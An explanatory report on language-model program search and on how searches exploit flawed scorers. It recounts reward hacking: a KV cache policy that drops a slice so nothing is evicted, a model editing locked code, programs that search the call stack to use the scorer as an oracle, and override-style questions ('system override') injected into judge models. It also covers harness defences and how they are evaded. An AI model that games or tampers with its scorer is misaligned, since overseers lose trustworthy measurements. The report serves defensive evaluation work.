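# Automated discovery of programs and agent scaffolds by language-model search: risks and oversight

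## How a language model searches for programs

Program search is a method of automated discovery in which a large language model writes many versions of a computer program. A separate piece of code, the scorer, runs each version and gives it a number, and the model then writes more versions based on the ones that scored well. Many researchers call the method code evolution because its outline comes from evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of solutions and keep the fitter ones. Since 2023, research groups have used it to find new mathematical constructions, faster code, and scaffolds, which are the prompts, tools, control flow and code around a language model that make it an agent.

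The method needs a task that a computer can grade. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the white paper on Google DeepMind's system of the same name, describes automated grading as both the key advantage of the approach and its limit. Running the code filters out the model's wrong suggestions, but the method can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand. The method therefore depends heavily on the scorer, which a person has to write.

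### The loop, worked on 26 circles

A small geometry problem has become the usual demonstration. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size, but they may not overlap or cross the edge. If circle i has its centre at (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i, the problem reads:

```
maximise    r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_26
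subject to  r_i <= x_i <= 1 - r_i   and   r_i <= y_i <= 1 - r_i
            distance(i, j) >= r_i + r_j   for each of the 325 pairs
```

Once the centres are fixed, a routine calculation (linear programming) gives the best radii, so the hard part is choosing the centres. Many arrangements fall short of the best one even though no small shift can improve them.

Most systems attack the problem with some variant of this loop, a simplified form of the pseudocode in the white paper:

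```
archive = [starting program, with its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose(archive)
    prompt = problem statement + examples + parent, with their scores
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    result = run the scorer on child, in a sandbox
    archive.add(child, result)
return the best program in the archive
```

A person supplies the problem statement, the scorer and the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, describes the starting program as typically naive. In the circle example, it could be a function that places 26 small circles on a grid and returns their centres and radii. Two comment lines mark the editable region, the part of the code the search may change. The code outside the markers, including the function the scorer calls, stays unchanged.

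The loop then picks a parent from the archive, the stored set of earlier candidates. Always picking the best one sounds sensible and works poorly. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, the paper on an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, compared several rules on the circle problem. Taking the top scorer every time gave fast early gains and then a plateau. Going back to the starting program every time did worst. The rule that kept improving gives each candidate a weight:

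```
weight_i = s(10 * (score_i - median score)) * 1 / (1 + children_i)
where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))
```

Suppose a packing program scores 0.1 above the median and has no children yet. Its weight is about 0.73. After one child the weight drops to 0.37, below the 0.5 of a median program with no children. The rule therefore favours high-scoring programs but shifts selection towards those with few children. Many systems also split the archive into islands, separate populations that grow from the same starting program and seldom exchange members, so that one early success cannot crowd out everything else. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run used an archive of 40 programs and two islands with no exchange between them.

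The next step is to build the prompt, which contains the parent's code, its score, any text feedback from the scorer, and a few other candidates as inspiration. It can also contain a lot of human knowledge. *Helix* (2026), which describes a similar system, prints its prompt for the 26 circles. That prompt includes the sum that AlphaEvolve had reached, a note that dense regions often follow hexagonal patterns, and advice that the best arrangements often need circles of different sizes. Readers need to check the prompt before judging what such a search found unaided.

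The model usually responds with a search-and-replace edit, which specifies the lines to remove and their replacements, but it can also rewrite the whole program or merge two candidates. On the circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve requested edits and rewrites 45% of the time each, and mergers the remaining 10%. If the new code changes anything outside the editable region, the system discards it and prompts the model again. ShinkaEvolve also filters out near-copies. It converts each program into a vector and compares it with those of earlier candidates. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, it uses a second model to judge whether the difference is meaningful. In ShinkaEvolve's tests, the vector comparison helped a lot and the second model added little.

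The new candidate runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the code can access, because no person has read the code yet. Scoring can take a lot of computation, so AlphaEvolve lets the user order tests from easiest to hardest, and it drops a candidate as soon as it fails an easy one.

The scorer for circle packing is short. The version in *EvoAlloc* (2026), a paper on using the scoring budget well, checks the boundary and overlap constraints, computes the radii and returns the objective. It is deterministic, so the same packing always gets the same score.

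Even here, the scorer's designer must choose a numerical tolerance. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that the scorer in OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, accepts violations of up to 0.000001, whereas AlphaEvolve's scorer accepts no overlap. Lange and colleagues ran their main search with the lenient scorer and obtained a sum of radii of 2.635983099. To pass the exact check, they had to shrink every radius by 0.00000001, which reduced the sum to 2.635982839. AlphaEvolve's packing sums to 2.63586276, so the lead is several hundred times larger than the correction, and the lenient scorer did not change which result was better. They also ran a search with the exact scorer from the start, which needed more candidates and reached 2.635977709, still ahead of AlphaEvolve. Other gaps in a scorer are more harmful because they allow scorer exploits, which are candidates that score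 highly through a fault in the scorer rather than by doing the task.

Finally, the system adds the candidate and its score to the archive, and the loop starts again. If the system also records each candidate's parent, a reader can later trace the winning candidate's lineage, the chain of parents and edits that led to it.

The winning programs that the language model finds search for good packings themselves, rather than storing a list of positions. The best program from ShinkaEvolve's run first lays the circles out in a spiral, with some at the corners and edges. It then alternates a standard gradient-based optimiser with simulated annealing, a technique that makes random moves and becomes less likely over time to accept those that worsen the result. The evolved program in *EvoAlloc* builds several starting layouts, runs simulated annealing on each for up to 35,000 steps, solves for the largest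 radii and returns the best result.

Novikov and colleagues deliberately set up many of their mathematical problems this way. They gave each candidate program the best construction so far and a fixed time budget, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. They suspect that a short program that builds the answer directly suits highly symmetric problems, while a custom search procedure suits irregular ones. Both the language model and the ordinary optimiser inside the candidate contribute to the result, and only a comparison with simpler baselines can separate their contributions.

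### From FunSearch to the open versions

The line of work goes back to December 2023, when Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, presented FunSearch, short for searching in the function space. They paired a pretrained language model with a systematic evaluator, partly as a remedy for the models' habit of making plausible but false statements. FunSearch was already a complete program search, but a narrow one. AlphaEvolve followed from the same company in May 2025, and Novikov and colleagues, some of whom had worked on FunSearch, compare the typical behaviour of the two:

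| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | One function, 10 to 20 lines of Python | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Language models | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | The strongest available; better models give better results |
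| Objectives | One | Several at once |

The number of samples probably matters most. A search that needs millions of candidates can use only a scorer that takes very little compute. Novikov and colleagues write that when a search needs only thousands, it becomes feasible to use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. The search can then include tasks such as training a small model to see how well it learns.

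Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. For the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square, AlphaEvolve raised the record for the sum of their radii from 2.634 to 2.6358.

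That last gain is about 0.07%, and ShinkaEvolve's further improvement is about 0.005%. The circle problem is now more useful for comparing how efficiently systems reach the record than for finding new geometry.

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but other groups soon wrote their own versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open implementations. ShinkaEvolve was designed mainly for efficiency, and its circle-packing run passed AlphaEvolve's score within 150 candidates. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another open system. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on 5 of 9 problems, and under equal budgets it did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9. The second comparison is more informative because the paper had to rely on published numbers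 for AlphaEvolve. The open systems seem similar enough that the choice among them may matter less than the quality of the scorer and the prompt, though nine problems are too few to settle this.

### The same loop, applied to scaffolds

The candidate program can also be the code of an agent, since nothing in the loop is specific to geometry. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a foundation model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Engineers normally write the scaffold by hand. It determines, for example, whether the model answers immediately or drafts several answers, criticises them and takes a vote.

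In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) proposed automating this work with a search, and the title's abbreviation, ADAS, has become the name of the field. They split the problem into a search algorithm, an evaluation function (called the scorer here) and a search space, the set of solutions the search can reach. Some earlier methods varied only the wording of an agent's prompts, so they could not find an agent with a different sequence of steps. Hu and colleagues let the search write the whole agent in Python, so in principle it can reach any agent.

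Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, uses a fixed meta-agent, which is a language model with instructions. The meta-agent sees an archive that the experimenters may seed with well-known hand-made designs. It describes an idea for a new agent in words, then writes the code as a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines supplies basic functions, such as calling the underlying model. The meta-agent reviews its design twice for novelty. The new agent then tries to answer a set of validation questions, and if its code crashes, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The agent and its score go into the archive. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes this family of methods as sampling, evaluating and iterating. The circle-packing search used the same loop, but its candidates were not agents.

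In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. GPT-4, the meta-agent, wrote agents for 25 rounds, and these ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 to save money. The search used 20 validation questions. Another 60, which played no part in the search or in choosing the winner, served as a held-out test. In the third round the meta-agent found a design that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs kept that pattern. The winning agent's feedback mechanism combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of these had scored especially well at the time, which is a reason to keep mediocre candidates in the archive. On other benchmarks, the discovered agents beat the hand-made ones by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 in mathematics.

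ShinkaEvolve shows that a system that searches for programs needs little change to search for agent scaffolds. Lange and colleagues took the system they had used to pack circles and had it evolve scaffolds that help a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer 30 questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Each scaffold could make at most 10 model calls per question. After 75 rounds, the best scaffold used seven calls. Three "experts" with different styles each solve the problem, three reviewers critique the solutions, and a final call writes the answer.

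A packing gets the same score every time the scorer checks it, but an agent built on a language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. With 20 validation questions, a single answer moves the score by five percentage points. Hu and colleagues ran each agent over the questions five times for this reason, and Lange and colleagues ran theirs three times.

Hu and colleagues write that an evaluation function could cover cost, delay or safety as well as performance, but in their experiments it covered only performance. Such a search will keep a scaffold that is more expensive or less safe than its parent, as long as it answers more questions correctly.

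### Four kinds of output

What a person has to check before trusting a result depends on what the search was for.

When the goal is a mathematical object, the program is only a means of finding it. The packing consists of 78 numbers, and a reader can confirm it by testing 325 distances and 104 edge conditions, without knowing anything about the model. Sometimes the check can also avoid rounding error. AlphaEvolve found 593 points in 11 dimensions that prove 593 equal spheres can touch a central one, where the earlier record was 592. Because the points have whole-number coordinates, anyone can verify the required inequality exactly. Such a check shows that the object is valid, but not that it is new or the best possible.

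A program that people intend to keep using is harder to verify, because it will meet inputs that its scoring did not cover. One of the contest problems that Lange and colleagues gave to ShinkaEvolve asks for a polygon that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The program has to do well on new maps, so they guided the search with the contest's public test cases and took the final score from private ones. Ordinary software must also handle rare cases correctly, be secure and be maintainable.

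A scaffold's behaviour depends on both its code and the language model it calls, and the model's behaviour varies from run to run and changes when someone swaps in a new version. Hu and colleagues argue that searching in code helps with safety because people can read and debug the result. Reading the code does help, but it has limits. A reader of the seven-call scaffold can see that it has a reviewer step, but not how the model will behave in that role. The scaffold therefore needs to be tested over repeated runs with the model it will use.

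A self-editing agent carries out the search by changing its own code. The standard example is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. In ADAS, by contrast, the meta-agent stays the same throughout the search, so a bad scaffold is just one bad entry in the archive. When an agent rewrites itself, a flaw in one version can affect how it writes the next, and testing only the final version may not show where the flaw came in. Ren and colleagues use "self-improvement" more broadly, for any agent that causes changes to its own model weights or scaffold.

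### Who uses it now

Program search has moved from research into a commercial product. Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and to all cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The customer provides a starting program and a deterministic scorer. Google generates candidate programs, and the customer's machines run them and return the scores. The customer therefore remains responsible for the quality of the scorer and for much of the work of running unread code safely.

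According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a run produces 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most, and can last up to seven days. The service records each program's parent. If the customer does not choose a language model, the service uses a default, which Google updates as newer models come out. The default has been Gemini 3.8 Flash since 29 September 2026 and is due to change to Gemini 4 Argon on 26 October. Two runs with identical settings a few weeks apart can therefore use different models.

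The announcement names more than a dozen users in fields from logistics to genomics. The payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks and reports that it doubled the speed of a training pipeline. The retailer Coolblue needed 200 rounds to cut the error of its demand forecast by over 5%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has run the loop on its Frontier supercomputer to speed up numerical code. A vendor collected these statements from its customers, and they include few details of method and no failures. They are therefore weak evidence for the size of the gains, though they are good evidence that organisations well outside AI research now run such searches. Google's announcements do not give the number of customers. Academic use is easier to see. For example, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to code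 that computes on encrypted data.

The search still takes human effort, but that effort now goes into specifying the problem and how solutions are scored. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that expert users worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that steered AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, quotes a practitioner who thinks the published results owe almost everything to well-designed environments and that the language models get too much attention. That may overstate the case, since AlphaEvolve's results improve with better models. InfoQ itself convincingly warns new customers that the search will exploit whatever the scorer fails to measure, for example by producing fast code that is wrong in ways the tests do not catch.

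## How the search exploits errors in the scorer

A program search keeps whatever scores highest, and a high score is never quite the same thing as doing the task well. For a candidate program p, write:

```
S(p) = V(p) + E(p)
```

S(p) is the score of candidate p, V(p) is its true value at the task, and E(p) is the scorer's error on it. A packing with a tiny overlap that the scorer tolerates has a tiny positive E, while a scorer exploit has a large one. E covers only faults that give the same wrong score on every run, not random noise in the scores.

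### Why picking the maximum also selects for error

Let p be the candidate with the highest score in a run, and let q be the candidate with the highest true value. Because p won, S(p) is at least S(q), and rearranging gives:

```
E(p) - E(q) >= V(q) - V(p) >= 0
```

The winner has the highest score, so the scorer's error on it (score minus true value) is at least as large as its error on the best candidate. If the two are different programs, the gap between these errors is at least as large as the value the user loses by getting the winner instead of the best candidate. This holds however the model writes its candidates, as long as the search picks the highest-scoring one.

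Longer runs make the problem worse, because V usually has a ceiling and E may not. No program can pack 26 circles better than the best possible packing, so genuine gains shrink as a run goes on, while one fault can add any amount to a score. More candidates also mean more chances to hit a rare fault. Suppose that only 1 candidate in 1,000 triggers it. An engineer who tries 20 programs by hand has a 2% chance of ever seeing it. A run of 5,000 independent candidates hits it with probability 1 - 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. The other sizes in this table are the default and the maximum for a run on Google's AlphaEvolve service:

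| Independent candidates | Fault hit by 1 in 1,000 | Fault hit by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The model makes most real candidates by editing earlier ones, so they are not independent. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, built 12 simple search systems and found that successive candidates differed less as a run went on, a pattern they call mode collapse. A run full of near-copies tries fewer distinct ideas than its length suggests, so 99.3% may overstate the chance of a first hit.

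Once the search finds an exploit, though, copying helps it spread. In these 12 systems the archive holds 15 candidates, and each new one replaces the lowest scorer. One of the rules for choosing a parent picks the top-ranked candidate about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. If an exploit ranks first, it is therefore the parent about half the time. If two of its children inherit the exploit and also outscore the sound programs, the rule picks one of the three about seven eighths of the time. Once 15 such programs exist, they fill the archive. The paper did not observe this outcome, which is calculated from the rule, but the calculation shows that a search may need little time to go from one exploit to an archive full of them.

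The paper mainly recommends starting a run from the best candidates of an earlier batch. This raised the final scores of three established search systems by 2% to 21%, but it would also carry any exploit in that batch into the whole run.

### Constraints checked only at sample points

Many mathematical conditions apply to infinitely many points, but a scorer can check only some of those points. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems, and their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, attributes a "cheating phenomenon" partly to this gap.

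Their clearest example is the very first problem they tried. The task was to find a function f that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

```
smallest value, over shifts t from 0 to 1, of the integral of f(x) f(x+t)
-------------------------------------------------------------------------
               (integral of the absolute value of f)^2
```

The ratio measures how well f overlaps with a shifted copy of itself at the worst shift. Earlier mathematicians had found a function that reaches 0.37 and proved that no function can exceed 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their scorer estimated the integrals numerically, using the function's values at a limited number of points and assuming that it behaves reasonably between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that violated this assumption in a way that inflated the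 estimate, producing impossibly high scores.

The researchers put this down to inexperience and moved on. They write that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step widths. The integrals of such functions reduce to finite sums, so the search could not hide anything between the sample points. The same restriction had already led to better bounds on the neighbouring problems.

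Scoring a candidate only at sampled points can make it look better or worse than it is, depending on the problem. Another of the 67 problems asks for a polynomial, with every coefficient 1 or -1, whose largest absolute value on a circle is as small as possible. A scorer that checks only sampled points misses any peak between them, which can make the polynomial look better than it is, so it made sense that the group checked the finished polynomials again on a finer grid. The group also looked for a counterexample to Schmeisser's conjecture, where a candidate scores well if some point in a region is far from every point in another set. Here a missed point can lower the score but never raise it, so the search gains nothing from the sampling error.

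Rounding leaves similar gaps. One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders might come closest at a point so far away that a computer's arithmetic is too coarse to tell touching from almost touching. The scorer therefore required every contact to fall inside a cube with sides of length 100. For a different problem, about where a function last changes sign, the group compared a fast scorer that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. A fast scorer lets the search try more candidates, but if the scorer is leaky, trying more candidates also makes the search more likely to find one that exploits its errors.

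A scorer can also be accurate but test too narrow a task. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles needed to leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of an n × n grid. The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but their scorer tested only perfect squares such as 36 and 2025. The search found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. The program examined in the paper was optimal for some other values of n but not all. The researchers restricted the tests deliberately and disclosed this, but a user who had read only the prompt would have taken the perfect score to mean that the solution was general.

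### Language models as judges

Some tasks have no formula for a score, so the scorer relies on another language model. Georgiev and colleagues tried this in two small games. Each evaluation took dozens or hundreds of model calls, so they used very cheap models.

In the first game, a candidate program earned 1,000 units of play money for correctly identifying a hidden mathematical function. Evaluating the function at a point cost 1 unit, and asking a simple question of an "oracle", a model with access to the function, cost 10. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs worded the question so that the oracle would sometimes repeat the function in its reply, with phrases like "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". From then on, the best programs were simply the quickest at getting the oracle to reveal the function, although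 its instructions prohibited this.

The researchers responded by restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counting any other reply as "yes". That closed the leak but revealed that the cheap model often got the harder questions wrong. The programs still beat a version of the game without model calls, but were less reliable than the group had hoped.

The other game was a logic puzzle with three guards in front of three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. The scorer ran all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, with cheap language models playing the guards, and averaged the winnings. AlphaEvolve soon found a correct strategy, which is to ask a guard what he would say if asked the real question. This strategy wins $110 every time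 if the guards follow the rules, but it scored $83 because the cheap models could not follow the nested question.

So E was about -$27 for a perfect solution. The search then spent its remaining effort on the wording of the questions:

| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked the correct nested question | $83 |
| Reworded the nested question | $93 |
| Addressed the guard by letter and told him to listen carefully | $94 |
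| Dropped the logic and asked for an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| Told the guard to answer as if he were the truth-teller | $98 |
| Claimed a system error that required truthful answers | $103 |
| Claimed a system override that suspended the guard's personality | $110 |

The first three rows follow the puzzle's rules. The last four do not, because a guard who always lies would lie in answer to those questions too. The scores rise steadily across both groups, so they don't show where the change happens. The researchers noticed it by reading the questions and the model's code comments. They report no fix and treat the episode as a curiosity, which seems fair for a toy puzzle. But anyone who uses a cheap model to grade a scaffold has a similar setup and should expect a search to find wording that the grader scores highly.

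### An output that nobody counted

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that came from deleting five characters. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of a prompt in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. For long prompts, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so an eviction policy decides which entries to discard. Each candidate in this search was a policy that rated the tokens and returned a list of those to keep. The scorer applied the policy and measured the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks.

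In two of four runs with OpenEvolve, the winning policy scored 95.6 on the full benchmark at a setting that should have removed 88% of the cache. With its cache intact, the model scores 95.7. Poudel and colleagues found this suspiciously close, looked at which tokens the policies kept, and discovered that they kept all of them. The model had changed the first of these lines into the second:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # the k highest-rated tokens
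return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # every token, reordered
```

The routine moves the k highest-rated tokens to the end of the list, and the suffix selects them. Without the suffix, the policy returns the whole list. The scorer never compared the length of that list with the number of tokens allowed, so a policy that discarded nothing received an almost perfect score.

The team made the scorer reject any list of the wrong length, put the suffix back into both programs and ran them again. The repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. AdaSnapKV, an existing hand-designed method, scores 70.6 on the same test, and the best policy in the paper, which came from a different run, scores about 84.6. The policy that the search originally returned did no compression, so it was worthless as a compression policy. The difference between 95.6 and 68.2 does not measure the scorer's error, because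 68.2 is the score of the repaired program.

The same fault recurred in a longer run, in code that the search was not supposed to change. The team had narrowed the editable region to the formula that rates the tokens, leaving the selection step outside it. At iteration 1,073 the leading program scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the paper's best policy at the same compression, and it used the same three signals as that policy. By iteration 1,264 the model had rewritten the selection step and dropped the suffix again, and the resulting program scored 95.6 and replaced the earlier, sound program as the search's best. Poudel and colleagues report the program from iteration 1,073 as the result of the run and discard the later one.

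Unlike ShinkaEvolve, the version of OpenEvolve used here did not discard edits outside the editable region. Its standard prompt also did not mention the markers for that region, so the model was not told that any part of the file was off-limits. Before the exploit at iteration 1,264, the model had already edited locked code, cutting a data structure from 22 fields to 5.

### Answers taken from the scorer

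In the CloudCast task, a program must plan how to send data to several cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. Sakarvadia and colleagues included CloudCast among their five tasks and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the programs. Sound solutions levelled off at a score of about 0.01, or a cost of roughly $99.

Reading the generated programs revealed that some did not plan routes from the information provided. The published example searches the call stack, the record of which functions are currently running, for the words "sim", "eval" and "runner". It then tries to use the functions it finds as an oracle, that is, to test many plans with the scorer's own code and return the best.

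Whether a program that calls its own scorer is exploiting it depends on what the search is for. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, Georgiev and colleagues let candidates call the scoring function as often as their time budget allowed, because they wanted only the mathematical object that the program found. In CloudCast, the goal is the planning algorithm itself. A company that deployed the algorithm would have no scorer for it to find in memory, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would perform there.

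Sakarvadia and colleagues dealt with the problem by excluding every CloudCast result that scored above 0.015, which corresponds to a cost of about $66. They say that exploits "typically" exceed that score, so some may not. A program that exploited an error in the scorer to raise its score from 0.0095 to 0.0099 would pass the filter and look like a good legitimate result. The filter would also exclude a genuine breakthrough that scored above 0.015. It is defensible for comparing search systems, but it would not be enough to approve a single program for use.

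A better-known case from February 2025 also involved answers that a program had not computed. Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which searched for faster code for graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers who ran the published code could not reproduce some of the largest gains. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases. In the three papers above, the researchers caught the problem themselves before publication, but this one was caught only after outsiders could run the code. Sakana later released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench.

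### How common exploits are

Nobody knows how common scorer exploits are in published results. The cases above are only those that somebody caught and chose to report. In one set of KV cache runs, two of four winners were exploits, but all the runs lacked the same check, so that fraction applies only to that scorer. Sakarvadia and colleagues do not say how many CloudCast programs they excluded. Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures, which is more than most papers do, but they also give no count of exploits.

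The way people noticed these cases also suggests that the record is incomplete. The function with the impossible ratio violated a proven limit of 0.411. The KV cache policies almost matched a model with its full cache, and the CloudCast programs scored far above the level where everything else had stopped. Each exploit was large enough to look suspicious next to a number the researchers already knew, but a smaller one would not have stood out this way. If the faulty cache policy had kept 20% of the tokens where the setting allowed 12%, its score might have risen by only a few points, and researchers could easily have mistaken it for a better policy. Such errors are especially hard to notice in open problems, because the true optimum is unknown and researchers are hoping for an improvement.

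An unexpected result can also be correct, so a surprising score is a reason to read the candidate, which may reveal a fault in either the scorer or the researchers' expectation. In one problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfy a certain inequality, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by ruling out all the others. It could not rule out quite as many as they expected. When they looked at the polynomials it had used, they realized they had not taken into account that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. They turned the numerical pattern into two new conjectured inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

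### Whether an exploit implies intent

The search loop can produce exploits without a model that knowingly breaks the rules, although terms like "cheating" and "reward hacking" suggest one. Language models make small mistakes in code. Most of these crash the program or lower its score, and the search discards them. A missing `[-k:]` happened to raise the score, so the search kept it. Random variation followed by selection is enough to explain that exploit, and the search would have kept the edit whatever the reason for it. The change to locked code doesn't require deliberate rule-breaking either, since nobody had told the model about the rule.

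The guard puzzle is harder to explain as a slip. The model wrote that it would replace the logical question with "a form of prompt injection", meaning text that overrides another model's instructions, and added that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". It then produced questions that did so. A program that searches the call stack for anything with "eval" in its name is also hard to explain as a slip. In both cases, the language model produced what reads as a plan to get around the task.

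This is still weak evidence for a lasting aim. The model worked inside a loop built to raise the score, and successive attempts showed that changing the wording raised it. Going from a politely reworded question at $94 to a misleading one at $96 was a small further step in the same direction. The text shows that the model could describe the exploit before using it, but not that it would look for exploits in a setting that did not reward them.

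The difference matters to someone running such a search mainly because it changes how likely the search is to find a fault. Accidents hit a fault at a roughly steady rate, which the 1 in 1,000 calculation describes reasonably well. A model that can reason about the scorer may find faults that accidents would almost never reach, and it probably finds more of them when it can see the scorer's code. Poudel and colleagues used a fairly small model with its reasoning switched off. They advise others to use a stronger reasoning model, which they think is more likely to stay within a limit that the software does not enforce, but they did not test this. It may well be true of slips like the missing suffix, but it is less reassuring about the CloudCast programs, where finding the scorer's functions took some skill.

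## Protecting the scorer during a search

People running a search can protect its scores without deciding whether the model meant to exploit the scorer. *Background*, part of a guide to cheating in agent evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that an unintended solution spoils a measurement regardless of what the model understood. Most defences therefore change the software around the model, and the first of them applies before a candidate's code runs.

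### Locking the code outside the editable region

Comments can mark the editable region, but only the harness, the software that runs the loop, can enforce it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends checking that nothing outside the region has changed. The check can compare the raw text or the syntax tree, a structured form of the code that ignores spacing and comments. It adds almost no overhead and would have stopped the later KV cache exploit, in which the model rewrote a locked selection step.

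The check does not address faults inside the region, where the earlier KV cache exploits arose. A smaller region leaves room for fewer such faults, but also for fewer discoveries. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open search systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They also advise restricting edits, and they found a similar trade-off in which functions a candidate may call. On one task, access to high-level library functions led only to trivial speed-ups. On CloudCast, exposing the simulator's internals led the model to waste attempts on irrelevant details.

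Google Cloud also suggests scanning each candidate for seven forbidden names (`sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`) and returning no score if one appears. Python code can use these to reach the operating system, examine running functions or alter other objects. The scan would probably have caught the CloudCast program that searched the call stack. But such a list covers only the routes its writer thought of. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that found one of the scorer's objects with `gc.get_objects()`, a memory-management function, and then changed how that object behaved. An ordinary assignment can make that change, so the whole exploit can avoid all seven names.

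### Setting parameters at run time

Some searches must be free to change nearly the whole file. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, built one around the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Training must bring the model's validation loss, a measure of its error in predicting unseen text, down to 3.28. A candidate program could fake that result by testing the model on easier text or redefining the loss.

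The language model can edit any line of the program, but the environment overwrites the critical settings when the program runs. It fixes the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation sequences, and it replaces the program's loss function with its own. It also protects the masks that stop the network from looking ahead at the words it has to predict. The search therefore can't discover a better loss function, a limitation that Jin and colleagues accept. Their best program, out of about 900 in the run, trained in 172.68 seconds, compared with a record of 175.2. They report no run without the protections, so nobody knows how many exploits the protections prevented.

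Injecting the right values can't correct a badly chosen score. This search ranked programs by the average time per training step multiplied by the final loss. A program that halved the step time would rank higher even if its loss rose from 3.28, the contest's threshold, to 5. Jin and colleagues handled this by applying the threshold separately when they selected acceptable programs.

### Running the scorer in a separate process

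If a candidate and its scorer share a Python process, the candidate can alter the scorer's objects in memory. KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-processor code, had this weakness. Its scorer checks a candidate's output against a reference program and then divides the reference program's running time by the candidate's. Zhong and colleagues explain that a candidate can replace the clock function with one that always returns zero, which makes any program look infinitely fast. The program that used `gc.get_objects()` instead lengthened the reference program's running time by making it do useless work before each timing, for a reported speed-up of 93,862 times.

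If the clock and the reference program run in a separate process, the candidate cannot reach them this way. It also cannot find the scorer's functions by searching the call stack, because they would not be on its stack. The separation has to cover files and the network too. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends preventing agents from editing any file used in scoring. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, which typically resets its tests before scoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, after finding that models looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

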